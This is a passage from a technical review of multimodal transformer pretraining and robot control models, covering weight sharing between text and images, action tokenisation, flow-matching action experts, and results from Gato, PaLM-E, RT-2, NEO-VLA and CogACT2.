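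In Tong and colleagues' comparison, the choice of visual features mattered more for images than for text. SigLIP 2 alone was better than a VAE at both interpreting and generating images, with a separately trained decoder turning its features back into pixels. Replacing the VAE with SigLIP 2 raised the score on a test of detailed prompts from 0.47 to 0.57 and slightly improved text perplexity, from 15.13 to 15.06. Models like BAGEL use both a VAE and an encoder that captures content, on the assumption that generation needs the VAE, but in this comparison using both encoders did worse than SigLIP 2 alone.

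Later layers of SigLIP 2 recognize objects better but keep less fine detail. From the first layer to the last, accuracy at naming the object in a photograph rises from 12.8% to 86.3%, while the quality of the rebuilt image falls from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels. Raw pixels gave the best text perplexity and came fairly close on questions about pictures, but produced worse images.

### Predicting the next view

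A world model predicts what a camera will show after a movement, which makes it possible to compare movements before making one. Tong and colleagues gave their transformer four frames from a moving robot's camera and a movement written as ordinary text, such as the distance forward and the angle of the turn, and had it generate the next frame. To plan a route, software sampled 120 two-second sequences of movements, had the model predict where each would lead, and averaged the five whose final predicted view looked most like a picture of the goal.

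A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion tokens of other data planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. Of the other data, unlabelled video helped most. In a second experiment, with 200 billion tokens in total, raising the share of navigation data above 1% (2 billion tokens) hardly improved planning. The team concludes that the ability to plan comes mainly from general training.

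That conclusion needs a qualification, because the researchers replaced the navigation data they removed with a mix of captioned pictures and videos labelled with descriptions of the actions in them. The model with 1% navigation data therefore had plenty of other examples linking written actions to changes in a scene. The result still matters to robotics teams, because labelled videos are much easier to collect than robot recordings. The model also produced plausible frames for commands unlike those in its navigation data, such as "get out of the shadow!", but the evidence for this is a set of selected examples.

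### Which abilities help which

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* separates three abilities: language, interpreting images and generating images. The researchers held the data for one ability at 50 billion tokens and added as many as 200 billion tokens for another.

| Added data | Language | Interpreting images | Generating images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | better | better |
| Pictures to interpret | slightly worse | – | better |
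| Pictures to generate | about the same | about the same | – |

Like Tong and colleagues, the researchers attribute the slight loss in language to the style of captions. They also used the asymmetry to choose a training mixture. In models with 13.5 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens, they cut image generation from 25% of the data to 5% and replaced it with text. Language accuracy rose from 52.9% to 54.3%, and the average score on questions about pictures rose from 41.4 to 43.1. Generated images followed their prompts slightly better, but their overall statistics matched those of real images slightly less closely.

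An experiment with computer-drawn scenes tested whether models could use a concept in one task after learning it only in another. The researchers removed a concept, such as the colour yellow, from the image-generation data but kept it in the captions and questions, or the reverse. The models could not use a colour or shape that they had met only in the other task. However, models that had only drawn one learned to answer questions about it faster than models that had never met it. Learning to interpret spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects helped the models draw them, but learning to draw them barely helped with interpreting them.

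The complexity of the data also mattered. The researchers trained models on 50 billion tokens of real text and 50 billion tokens of images, and made the images progressively more complex. With plain coloured backgrounds, text perplexity was 0.211 better than for a text-only model. With real photographs it was 0.075 worse, and with video 0.052 worse. In the reverse test, "text" made only of repeated letters improved image generation more than real text did. The study concludes that simple data in one modality helps the other, while two complex modalities compete for the model's capacity.

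The word "synergy" is misleading here. A plain red square can't teach a model anything about English, so the improvement more likely comes from a side effect on training than from transferred knowledge. All these differences are also small, roughly 1% of the perplexity or less, and the study used a single random seed. Tong and colleagues found that video slightly helped text in a similar model with far more training, so it is unsettled whether video helps or hurts.

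### Spatial reasoning without pictures

The best candidate for knowledge passing from pictures to language comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested their encoder-free models on mazes and maps described only in words. The table compares models trained on text alone with models trained on the same text plus 75 billion multimodal tokens.

| Active weights | Text only | Text and pictures |
|---|---|---|
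| 71 million | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| 128 million | 27.9% | 30.2% |
| 340 million | 26.4% | 32.4% |
| 590 million | 29.9% | 38.9% |
| 874 million | 32.7% | 33.1% |
| 3 billion | 36.0% | 41.4% |

Five of the six models did better with pictures, and the largest gained 5.5 points. The advantage almost disappears at 874 million weights, although Wu and colleagues describe it as growing with size. Scores also vary a lot during training. The largest text-only model scored 40.3% after 225 billion tokens and 36.0% at the end. At 3 billion weights, models with a third or two thirds as many multimodal tokens also beat the text-only model at the end of training, scoring 39.3% and 38.0%. The gain is most likely real but modest. It could come from the pictures or from the layout descriptions in the accompanying text, since the comparison did not include a model trained on that text without the pictures.

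### Vision laziness

Text and images can also compete when a model starts on images late and neglects them, which is called vision laziness. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes five models trained on different amounts of text, from zero to 800 billion tokens, and then on the same 200 billion tokens, half text and half image data. The feed-forward networks for images started from random weights in all five models, so any difference between these networks had to come from the earlier text training.

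The more text a model had processed beforehand, the less it used its visual parts. The image networks produced smaller outputs during and after training, and the vectors for the markers around each image were smaller too. The tokens also attended less to the image. When a model wrote a caption, its words drew less on the image and more on the preceding text. The attention figures are the most direct evidence, because a small output can still carry a lot of information.

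The researchers' explanation is that a language model can often guess the answer to a question about a picture from the question alone, so training does less to make it learn from the pixels. All five models had the same amount of image data, so a lack of it can't be the cause. In the larger models, though, adding images late had only a small effect on answers, lowering the average score on picture questions from 41.4 to 40.7 with equal amounts of image data. The weakness would matter most when a scene is unusual. For example, a model that relied on language might describe a mug on a shelf as upright when the camera image shows that it has tipped over.

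### Do models trained apart end up alike?

Transfer between modalities would be easier to explain if language and vision models represented the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they increasingly do. A network represents each input as a vector, and the distances between these vectors show which inputs it treats as similar. A vision model might place a photograph of a mug closer to one of a cup than to one of a bicycle, and a language model might do the same with their captions. Huh and colleagues found that these patterns of distance become more alike across the two kinds of model as the models get larger. They suggest that different networks are approaching one statistical model of reality, an idea they named after Plato's ideal forms.

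*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports this for a broad range of models, and found that what vision and language models share also reflects fine distinctions in human judgments. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights using a common similarity score from 0 to 1. Trained models scored 0.612, but untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, so some of the similarity must come from the transformer design, not from training. The limited agreement between models was mainly in how they process their input, and it was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The study didn't compare language with vision, but its result for untrained models suggests that any similarity score between two transformers may partly reflect their shared design.

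*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests what the vectors do, which a similarity score can't establish. For each word, the researchers computed the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. The sets of vectors from vision and language models mostly matched after a rotation. The researchers then took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to some of the image tokens in a vision-language model. This changed the object that the model reported in that part of the picture. But a vision-language model has already learned to connect images with words, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models that have only processed images.

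*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also claims support for the hypothesis, because training on text improved image generation even without a prompt. The paper's own results weaken this argument, since training on repeated letters, which contain no information about the world, helped more than training on real text.

If the hypothesis is right, it doesn't clearly favour joint training, because models that reach similar representations separately should be easy to connect afterwards. LLaVA, for example, connected CLIP to Vicuna with a single matrix.

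### Which weights to share

Most of these results support sharing some weights and separating others. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested this by giving text and images separate copies of different parts of the transformer. The table shows the change relative to separate models, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Parts with separate weights | Text perplexity | Image loss |
|---|---|---|
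| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward networks | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feed-forward networks and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Everything tested | about 0 | about 0 |

Text and images competed when they shared all the weights, but helped each other when only the feed-forward networks were separate. However, the researchers used toy data to make the differences visible. They measured text perplexity with plain backgrounds as the images, and image loss with repeated letters as the text. The versions with separate attention also prevented text and image tokens from attending to each other, so they don't show the effect of separate attention weights alone.

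Tong and colleagues tested separate feed-forward networks on real data. Text perplexity improved from 15.93 to 15.13, and the score for image generation rose from 0.45 to 0.47. The separate networks added weights to the model but no computation per token, because each token still passes through only one feed-forward network per layer.

### An image token and a text token in one layer

Suppose the input is a photograph of a red mug, cut into 256 image tokens, followed by the words "the mug is red". One image token covers the handle, and one text token stands for "mug". In the standard model of Tong and colleagues, each is a vector of 2,048 numbers, and a layer processes them as follows:

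1. The layer rescales both vectors and multiplies them by the same matrices, which gives each token its queries, keys and values.
2. The handle token gathers information from the other 255 image tokens. It gathers nothing from the words, because they come later.
3. The "mug" token gathers information from all 256 image tokens and from "the". If its query matches the key of the handle token, it takes in much of that token's value.
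4. The layer adds the gathered information to each token's vector.
5. The handle token goes through the image feed-forward network, and "mug" goes through the text one. The two networks have the same shape but different weights.
6. The layer adds each result to its token and passes all the tokens to the next layer, where they can again exchange information.

*Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changes the first step as well, giving each modality its own attention matrices and normalisation along with its own feed-forward network. The query for "mug" then comes from a text matrix and the key for the handle from an image matrix. The layer still compares them, so training has to make the two sets of matrices produce compatible queries and keys. A 7-billion-weight model of this kind matched a version of Chameleon with fully shared weights while using 55.8% of the computation.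 Evidently, a model can combine information from text and images without sharing weights between them.

A mixture of experts leaves the division of labour to training. In step 5, a small learned router scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the best 16. Text and images may use the same experts or different ones. Tong and colleagues classified the experts with a simple score:

S = (R_text − R_image) / (R_text + R_image)

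R is the rate at which the router selects an expert for tokens of that modality. An expert with a rate of 8% for text and 2% for images scores 0.6. The team counts an expert as a text expert if it scores above 0.5 and as an image expert if it scores below −0.5. Most were text experts, particularly in the early layers, while later layers had more image experts and more that served both. The model used nearly the same experts to interpret images as to generate them, with correlations of at least 0.90 in every layer.

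This uneven split suits text and images because they scale differently. In Tong and colleagues' fits, when compute grows tenfold, the best text model has 3.0 times as many weights and the best image model 2.3 times as many, with the rest of the compute going to more data. If the fits are extrapolated from one billion to one trillion weights, the ideal ratio of image data to text grows 51-fold, or about 10-fold with a mixture of experts. Both figures come from fits to much smaller models, but they suggest why a fixed, equal split of weights is a poor compromise.

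In a direct comparison, the mixture of experts reached a text perplexity of 12.49, against 15.06 for separate feed-forward networks, and also beat Mixture-of-Transformers. Computation per token was the same, but the expert model had 13.5 billion weights in total and the model with separate feed-forward networks had 2.3 billion, so much of the gain may come from size. Comparison with single-modality models gives a better idea of the remaining interference. At the largest compute budget, the mixed expert model had a perplexity of 12.3 on web text, against 12.0 for a text-only expert model. Without experts, the mixed model did slightly better than the text-only one, at 13.3 against 13.6. Experts make the model better overall, but these figures don't show that they reduce competition between kinds of data.

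### How much of the model is still shared?

The published dimensions of the standard model with separate feed-forward networks are enough to count its shared weights. The model has 16 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 text tokens.

| Part | Weights, in millions | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 168 | text and images |
| Text feed-forward networks | 805 | text |
| Image feed-forward networks | 805 | images |
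| Tables for reading and writing text tokens | 525 | text |

Text and images share only about 7% of the 2.3 billion weights, or about 9% if the text tables are left out. In Mixture-of-Transformers, the layers share no weights between modalities, but every token can still receive information from every other token.

"One architecture" therefore means that these models have one sequence, one type of layer and one attention operation connecting all the tokens, and that developers train the whole transformer together, but not that one set of weights processes everything. The common attention operation is enough to combine a camera image with an instruction, but this doesn't show that learning from one modality improves another. The evidence for such improvement is strongest from text to images and much weaker from images to text.

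## How does the same model produce actions?

After a transformer combines a camera image with an instruction, it must turn the result into an action. A few words can describe a mouse click, but a robot arm typically needs seven numbers several times a second. Some models write actions as ordinary text, some choose them from a list of special tokens, and others use a small attached network to produce continuous numbers. The choice affects precision and speed, and determines how many weights the actions share with text and images.

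### Actions written as text

A language model can produce actions as text without being modified. It writes a command in a fixed format, known as a tool call, that names a function and supplies its inputs, and ordinary software carries out the command. A computer-use agent, for example, receives a screenshot and a goal and writes something like "click 412, 230". The software clicks on that pixel, takes a new screenshot and adds it to the sequence, and the model writes the next command.

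Text works well for computer actions because a button usually stays in place while the model spends two seconds writing, and a click can land anywhere inside it.

*PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses text to direct robots. When a person reports a spilled drink, the model writes a plan with steps such as finding a sponge, picking it up and bringing it over. A separate, smaller network turns each step into arm movements. PaLM-E then receives a new image and can change the plan if something went wrong, but the plan can only use skills that the smaller network already has.

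A model can also write the movement itself as text. In one experiment in *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a model with 3 billion weights pushed blocks around a simulated table by writing two whole numbers between −10 and 10, one for each direction. It succeeded in 90% of trials, with a margin of error of 10 points, compared with 77% for the best earlier system. Picking up a mug would require more detailed instructions than the two coarse numbers used to push a block across a flat surface.

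### Actions as numbered bins

For a full robot arm, Brohan and colleagues used eight whole numbers per action. Three give the change in the hand's position, three give the change in its rotation, one gives how far the gripper is open, and one indicates that the task is finished. The first seven represent continuous quantities, so the software divides each range into 256 equal bins and the model chooses a bin for each quantity.

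Suppose a quantity runs from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.30. With 256 bins, each bin is 2/256, or about 0.0078, wide. The value is 1.30 above the bottom of the range, or 166.4 bin widths, so it falls in bin 166, counting from 0. The robot's software converts the bin back to its midpoint, 0.3008, which is about 0.0008 too high. The largest possible error is half a bin, or 0.0039. If the range represents movements of up to 5 centimetres either way, that error is about 0.2 millimetres, so rounding is rarely the main problem.

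The model needs no new weights to produce actions. One of RT-2's two base models already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000. In the other, the developers reassigned the 256 rarest text tokens to the action bins. During a robot task, the software lets the model choose only among valid action tokens, so it can't answer with a word.

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model with 7 billion weights that uses the same method. Its text vocabulary had only 100 spare tokens, so its developers overwrote the 256 rarest tokens to represent actions. They trained it with the usual next-token loss, applied only to the action tokens. According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), OpenVLA spreads its bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training movements, so a few extreme movements don't stretch the range. If nearly all movements stay within 2 centimetres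 but a few reach 20, bins over the full range would be ten times as wide.

The cross-entropy loss ignores the order of the bins. If the correct bin is 166, choosing bin 167 is treated as just as wrong as choosing bin 20, although bin 167 would hardly change the robot's movement. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) reports that after further training on artificially varied instructions, OpenVLA chose the exact bin slightly less often but came within five bins clearly more often. Five bins are about 0.04 on the scale from −1 to 1, so the model may have improved even though its exact-bin accuracy fell.

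Bins work less well when the robot needs many commands per second. *TokenPB* (2026) explains that neighbouring commands are then so similar that a model can get a low loss by copying the previous token. Suppose a joint's target position changes by 0.1 per second on the scale from −1 to 1. At 50 commands per second, it moves 0.002 per command, about a quarter of a bin, so repeating the last bin is right roughly three times out of four. Training rewards this copying more than learning when to start, stop or turn.

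### Compressing a whole movement

Models can avoid some of this repetition by predicting an action chunk, a short run of future movements, in one go. With plain bins, a chunk of 50 moments with seven numbers each takes 350 tokens. *FAST* (2025) introduces a method that shortens chunks much as the JPEG format shortens photographs:

1. Software rescales the training movements to a common range.
2. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the values for each joint or direction as a sum of waves, from slow to fast.
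3. The software multiplies the strength of each wave by 10 and rounds it to a whole number. Smooth movements contain few fast waves, so most of these numbers become zero.
4. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build text tokens, gives frequent runs of numbers a single token. The resulting vocabulary has 1,024 tokens.

Suppose a joint takes the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With the standard scaling, the discrete cosine transform gives 0.50, −0.22, 0 and −0.02. Multiplying these by 10 and rounding gives 5, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the steps gives 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38. The movement is slightly off at both ends, but two nonzero numbers describe it instead of four, and the saving is greater for a long, smooth chunk.

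The waves in FAST are fixed in advance. *ActionPiece* (2026) lists several newer methods that learn a codebook of movements instead. Among them, FASTer uses several codebooks in sequence, as audio codecs do, and OAT puts the rough movement in the first tokens and the details in later ones. ActionPiece trains its codes to preserve the order of similar movements, so picking a neighbouring code by mistake should do less harm.

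### Continuous movement from an action expert

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, avoided tokens for actions altogether. Their team at the company Physical Intelligence started from PaliGemma, an open model of 3 billion weights that takes in images and text. This is the backbone, the large pretrained transformer to which they attached other parts. They added a network of 300 million weights for joint readings and movements, called an action expert, and trained it by flow matching. The complete model, π0, produces a movement as follows:

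1. The backbone processes two or three camera images and the instruction, and the software stores the resulting keys and values from its layers.
2. The software creates 50 action tokens, one for each future moment, and fills them with random noise.
3. The action tokens pass through the expert. They gather information from the stored keys and values and from one another.
4. The expert predicts how each number should change, and the software moves all the numbers a tenth of the way.
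5. The software repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has made ten such moves, and the robot carries out the result.

The training formula is the one used for generating images, with movements in place of patches. Suppose the correct value is 0.8 and the noise is −0.2. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.05, and the expert has to predict the velocity, 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0. Three quarters of the way remain, so moving at that velocity takes the value from 0.05 to 0.8. (Black and colleagues print the velocity with the opposite sign, but their rule for generating movements works only with the sign used here.)

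Flow matching handles situations with several correct actions better than training a network to output the correct numbers directly. If some demonstrations pass to the left of an obstacle and others to the right, a network trained on squared error learns the average and drives the arm into the obstacle. With flow matching, the arm can go to either side, depending on the starting noise. Bins can also represent both options, since the model assigns a probability to each bin, but the model has to produce the tokens one after another.

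The expert also saves time, because the large backbone runs only once per chunk while the small expert runs ten times. Black and colleagues used π0 to control robots at up to 50 commands per second, compared with one to three for the largest RT-2 model.

Like Transfusion, π0 combines a transformer with a loss for continuous outputs, but Black and colleagues found that separate weights for the robot's tokens worked better. Separate feed-forward networks also helped with text and images. Attention still connects all the parts, but during generation information flows only from the backbone to the movements.

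*π*0.6* (2025) describes a later model in the series, with a 4-billion-weight backbone and an 860-million-weight expert. The expert starts with random weights, so its early errors could damage what the backbone learned from the web. To prevent this, the developers block the expert's training signal from reaching the backbone. They also train the backbone to predict the same movements in the form of FAST tokens, so that it still learns about control. Its training on images and text from the web continues too. The expert predicts the continuous movement without receiving the FAST tokens as input.

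| Model | Form of actions | Total weights, in billions | Weights used only for robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | 256 bins | up to 55 | none |
| OpenVLA | 256 bins | about 7 | none |
| π0 | flow matching | 3.3 | about 9% |
| π*0.6 | flow matching, with FAST tokens in training | about 4.9 | about 18% |

### Gato: 604 tasks with the same weights

The models with action experts share a design across text, images and movement but reserve some weights for movement. Before them, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) ran the first large test of fully shared weights in *A Generalist Agent*. They trained a transformer called Gato on 604 tasks, including video games, simulated robots, a real robot arm, image captions and conversation. They noted that systems before Gato often used the same design for many control tasks but trained separate weights for each.

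Gato turns everything into one sequence. Words become tokens numbered below 32,000, and continuous values such as joint angles are sorted into 1,024 bins numbered from 32,000 up. Images enter as patches of 16 by 16 pixels. At each timestep, the sequence contains the observation, a separator and then the action. The training loss applies only to text and actions, so Gato is not trained to predict images.

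Several tasks can look identical at the start, so the model needs some indication of which one to do. The researchers began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another recording of the same task. In tests, they prompted Gato with a successful demonstration. They kept the model to 1.2 billion weights so that it could control a real robot in real time.

Gato reached at least half the score of a specialised expert on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human player on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44, so at this size generality reduced performance on Atari. On the real robot, Gato stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as well as a network trained only for stacking. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong.

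A model can score well on many tasks even if learning one didn't help it learn the others. To test whether it did, Reed and colleagues trained a smaller version of their model without four of the tasks, then fine-tuned it on a few demonstrations of each omitted task.

| New task | Pretraining on all data | Pretraining on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole, without images | best result | no benefit |
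| Assembly with a simulated arm, without images | best result | worse than no pretraining |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | no better than data from the same world alone | some benefit |
| Boxing on Atari | worse than no pretraining | worse than no pretraining |

In the first two tasks, pretraining on other control data helped, but pretraining on text and photographs didn't. Text and photographs helped only in the 3D world, perhaps because its images look fairly natural. No form of pretraining helped with the Atari boxing game, perhaps because it looks unlike anything else in the data.

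Gato also adapted to a new goal on the real robot. Its robot training data showed only red blocks being stacked on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded in 60% of trials, while a network trained from scratch on that task succeeded in 0.5%. Gato's fine-tuning data also included some simulated examples, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap. The new task was also close to the old one, with the same arm and a similar movement.

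### PaLM-E: more transfer, but only in planning

Driess and colleagues found much stronger transfer a year later. The largest PaLM-E combines a language model with 540 billion weights and an image encoder with 22 billion. Only 8.9% of its training mixture came from robots, and the rest was mainly images and text from the web.

The clearest test used a simulated robot that had to plan how to grasp and stack objects, with only 320 examples for each of two kinds of planning task. A 12-billion-weight PaLM-E trained only on this robot's data solved 30.6% of one kind and 32.9% of the other. When trained on the full data mixture, it solved 74.1% and 74.6%. The language model's weights were frozen in both cases, so the difference came from better training of the image encoder.

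The mixture contained data from other robots as well as the web, so this comparison can't separate their effects. A second test suggests that pretraining alone sometimes provides most of the benefit. A mobile robot had to judge from an image whether an action had succeeded. PaLM-E scored 0.54 out of 1 when trained from scratch on that robot's data and 0.91 when it started from pretrained networks. Adding the full mixture left the score at 0.91.

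A better description of the scene helped as much as the mixture. In the stacking test, Driess and colleagues replaced the standard image encoder with one designed to divide a scene into three-dimensional objects. Although that encoder had not been trained on a large web collection, PaLM-E solved 82.5% and 76.2% of the tasks. As with the Perceiver, assumptions built into the network could replace a lot of data.

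Training on images and robot data reduced the 12-billion-weight PaLM-E's performance at generating text by 87.3% relative to the original language model, but reduced the largest PaLM-E's by only 3.9%. Competition between modalities similarly faded as models grew in Aghajanyan and colleagues' experiments. Driess and colleagues could prevent the damage to PaLM-E's language skills by freezing the language model.

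PaLM-E and Gato test different claims. Gato produced both text and movements with one set of weights, but training on text and images helped it little. PaLM-E benefited greatly from training on a broader mixture of data, but it only wrote instructions, which are much closer to the language model's original task than motor commands are.

### What web data teaches a robot

RT-2 combined the two approaches by using the weights of a pretrained model to produce movements. Brohan and colleagues continued to train it on web images and text alongside the robot data, and tested it in about 6,000 trials. On familiar tasks, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, a robot transformer with only 35 million weights. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about twice as often.

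The gain was larger when an instruction depended on knowledge missing from the robot data. RT-2 could move an apple to a particular number or a can to a person with glasses, and the best version succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1. It used movements from its robot training in new situations, but learned no new movements from the web.

A 5-billion-weight version of RT-2 trained from scratch on robot data performed very poorly, so pretraining was essential at that size. The model also generalised better when web data was kept in the mix during robot training than when it trained on robot data alone, presumably because it forgot less of its pretraining. The comparison with RT-1 shows the effect of pretraining less clearly, because the two models also differ in size.

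A vision-language model that answers questions about images better doesn't necessarily control a robot better. *VLM4VLA* (2026) attached the same small set of new weights to different pretrained vision-language models and trained them for control. It concludes that general skill with images and text is necessary for good control but not sufficient, and even improving a model on specific skills related to robotics didn't guarantee better control. The main weakness was in the visual part of the model. Training the image encoder on information relevant to control helped consistently, even when the encoder was frozen afterwards.

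This is plausible for encoders trained on captions, which rarely mention which way a mug's handle points, because the gripper needs to know.

### NEO-VLA: control without an image encoder

In November 2026, Fan and colleagues tested whether a model could control a robot without the image encoder. Their NEO-VLA combines an encoder-free backbone of 2 billion weights and 40 layers with an action expert trained by flow matching. Images enter through NEO's patch layers. The model receives current and previous images from up to three cameras, with at most 88 tokens per image and 528 in total. It also receives text describing the robot, its control rate and the task, and six tokens holding the robot's current and previous joint readings.

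The expert produces actions in chunks of 30 future moments. Each moment has 26 numbers for each of two arms and 8 for the rest of the body, so a chunk has 1,800 numbers. Most robots lack some of these parts, so the software masks the unused numbers, which lets one network learn from many kinds of robot body. For pretraining, the developers collected about 9,900 hours of recordings, including simulations, from nine public sources.

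They used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, to compare their backbone with two that have encoders. All three used the same expert design and robot data. In the "frozen" column, only the expert learned from that data, while in the "fully trained" column the backbone did too.

| Backbone | Image encoder | Weights, in billions | Frozen | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
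| Qwen3-VL | yes | 2 | 79.5% | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 | yes | 4 | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| NEO-VLA | no | 2 | 90.9% | 95.3% |

NEO-VLA's frozen backbone was about as good as the other two after full training. Fan and colleagues caution that the backbones differ in pretraining and capacity, so the results can't show that removing the encoder caused the whole gain. A backbone with an encoder might have done equally well if its developers had trained it on the same images and text.

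An additional test with Qwen3-VL suggests that the encoder's training is a large part of the problem. Training only the encoder and the action expert, with the language layers frozen, raised success from 79.5% to 89.2%, close to the 90.8% from full training. This fits the finding in *VLM4VLA* that the visual part is the main weakness. With further training, the encoder can evidently learn much of the information a robot needs that its original training didn't provide.

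### Which layers are useful for movement?

An action expert can gather information from any layer of the backbone. Fan and colleagues tried several choices with an expert of 28 layers:

| Backbone layers used | Frozen | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| First 28 | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| 28 spread across all 40 | 90.9% | 95.3% |
| Last 28 | 86.7% | 92.5% |

Early layers were the most useful when the backbone was frozen, and a spread of layers was best after full training. The version with the first 28 layers also leaves out the last 12, so it doesn't isolate the effect of which layers are read. But the other two versions keep all 40 layers, and of those, the one with access to early layers also did better.

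The researchers then replaced the stored keys and values at one layer with those from a different scene. The error in the arm's movement grew most when they did this at layers 0 to 10. Random noise of similar strength had almost no effect, so the content of those layers mattered. Hiding the wrist camera had its strongest effect around layers 6 to 10, while hiding the instruction mattered most at the first layer.

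A likely explanation is that early layers still contain exact edges and positions, while later layers increasingly prepare the next word. In the smaller NEO, the first twelve layers act as an encoder. If NEO-VLA's 40 layers follow the same plan, the expert limited to the last 28 can access only the language model, not the layers that first process the picture.

Giving the expert access to intermediate layers of Qwen3-VL's encoder didn't produce the same benefit. With a frozen backbone, success fell from 79.5% to 64.9%, and after full training it was practically unchanged. Early visual features therefore help only if pretraining has put them in a form the expert can use.

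On a real robot, NEO-VLA completed 42 of 60 trials across three tasks with balls, cans and rolls of tape. π0.5, an encoder-based model from the π0 series, completed 37. A difference of five trials is weak evidence about encoders.

### Does it help to keep training on images and text?

Fan and colleagues also compared two ways to train NEO-VLA for its final tasks, one using only robot data and the other keeping questions, captions and documents in the training data as well. They trained both models in tidy simulated scenes and tested them in scenes with randomised appearance. The model trained on mixed data succeeded in 69.4% of trials, compared with 10.7% for the model trained on robot data alone.

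The mixed model also kept its skill with images. Its scores on five sets of questions stayed within 1.5 points of the original or improved, while the other model could no longer write valid text. This is strong evidence that forgetting can harm control. But Fan and colleagues don't report how the other model did in tidy scenes, so its low score may reflect a general failure of training as well as poor generalisation.

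*CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with an encoder-based model of 2.4 billion weights. Its action network receives only the tokens from the backbone's final layer, yet the model scored 99.4% on LIBERO and 74.0% when moving from tidy to randomised scenes. NEO-VLA's best scores on these tests were 97.4% and 69.4%. The two projects used different data and training, but a model doesn't need direct access to early layers to perform well. CogACT2's action network also processes the image and text tokens further and helps train the backbone, so useful detail can survive to the last layer.

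CogACT2 adds ImageAct, a method that creates movement examples from still photographs. It estimates the distance to each object, places a virtual robot in the picture, and calculates how the robot's gripper would have to move to follow an instruction such as "touch the mug". One photograph can provide many examples, with different objects, tasks, robots and starting positions. The filtered collection has about 24 million images. No robot carries out these movements, so the examples contain no information about weight, friction or slipping.

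The team compared ImageAct with ordinary questions and answers about the same pictures. To answer these questions, the model had to write the positions of objects as text. Every version also used recordings of robots and human hands. The last column measures whether the robot followed new instructions in a fixed scene.

| Added training data | Tidy scenes | Randomised scenes | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
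| None | 87.9% | 61.9% | 51.7% |
| ImageAct | 89.5% | 64.4% | 55.2% |
| Questions and answers about the same images | 85.1% | 59.2% | 41.3% |

The text-based training did worse than adding nothing, which seems to contradict the benefit Fan and colleagues found. The likely reason is the choice of data. NEO-VLA's mixture covered many kinds of questions and images, while CogACT2's was a narrow exercise in writing coordinates. The two teams also worked at different stages of training, with Fan and colleagues trying to prevent forgetting during a model's final training and the CogACT2 team testing an addition to pretraining.

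Small differences in this table may be due to chance. When Liang, Luo and colleagues raised the share of ImageAct data in steps, the score in randomised scenes went from 67.1% to 64.4% and then to 65.9%, with no clear trend. Chance is much less likely to explain the 14-point gap in the last column between the two uses of the same images.

Robot pretraining had an even larger effect. In randomised scenes, the full CogACT2 scored 35 points higher than a version that started from the same vision-language model but had no pretraining on actions. In tidy scenes, the gain was only 3.5 points. These results suggest that varied examples of movement contribute more to reliable control than web data does, although web data gives a robot a useful start.

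The team also strengthened the effect of the instruction without using more data. During training, they sometimes left the instruction out, so the model learned to predict movements with and without it. At run time, the software compares the two predictions and exaggerates the difference. This raised the success rate in randomised scenes from 70.7% to 74.0%, perhaps because the robot relied less on the look of a familiar scene and so was less likely to repeat the usual movement.

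### Policies that also predict future images

Another group of models, called world-action models, predicts both how the scene will change and how the robot should move. Tong and colleagues' world model, by contrast, is given the movement and predicts only the resulting view.

*CogACT2* gives an overview of several ways to build these models. Some developers adapt a video generator to control a robot, and others connect actions to predicted images or to a compressed description of how the scene will change. A model can also practice prediction as an extra task during training but produce only actions at run time, so the robot doesn't have to wait for it to generate video.

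Predicting images gives the network much more to learn from each recording than predicting actions does. CogACT2 describes 30 moments of two-armed movement with 600 numbers, while one small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. To predict the image, the network has to learn that a pushed mug slides and a released one falls. It can also learn this from video without recorded actions. But most pixels belong to the background, so a model can use much of its capacity on wallpaper and shadows that are irrelevant to the task.

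Learning to predict video gives a model a good starting point for control, at least in familiar scenes. Cosmos Policy, adapted from a video generator without pretraining on robot data, scored 98.5% on LIBERO, close to CogACT2's 99.4%. Fast-WAM, another world-action model without robot pretraining, scored 77.8% in tidy scenes but only 1.9% in randomised ones after training on tidy scenes alone.

On RoboDojo, a harder set of manipulation tasks, the video-predicting VPP2 completed 32.3% of tasks and CogACT2 completed 26.5%. VPP2 has 19.1 billion weights, about eight times as many as CogACT2, so its lead may come as much from size as from prediction. InternW0-Δ, an 8.6-billion-weight model that uses prediction in training but generates actions directly, completed 23.9%.

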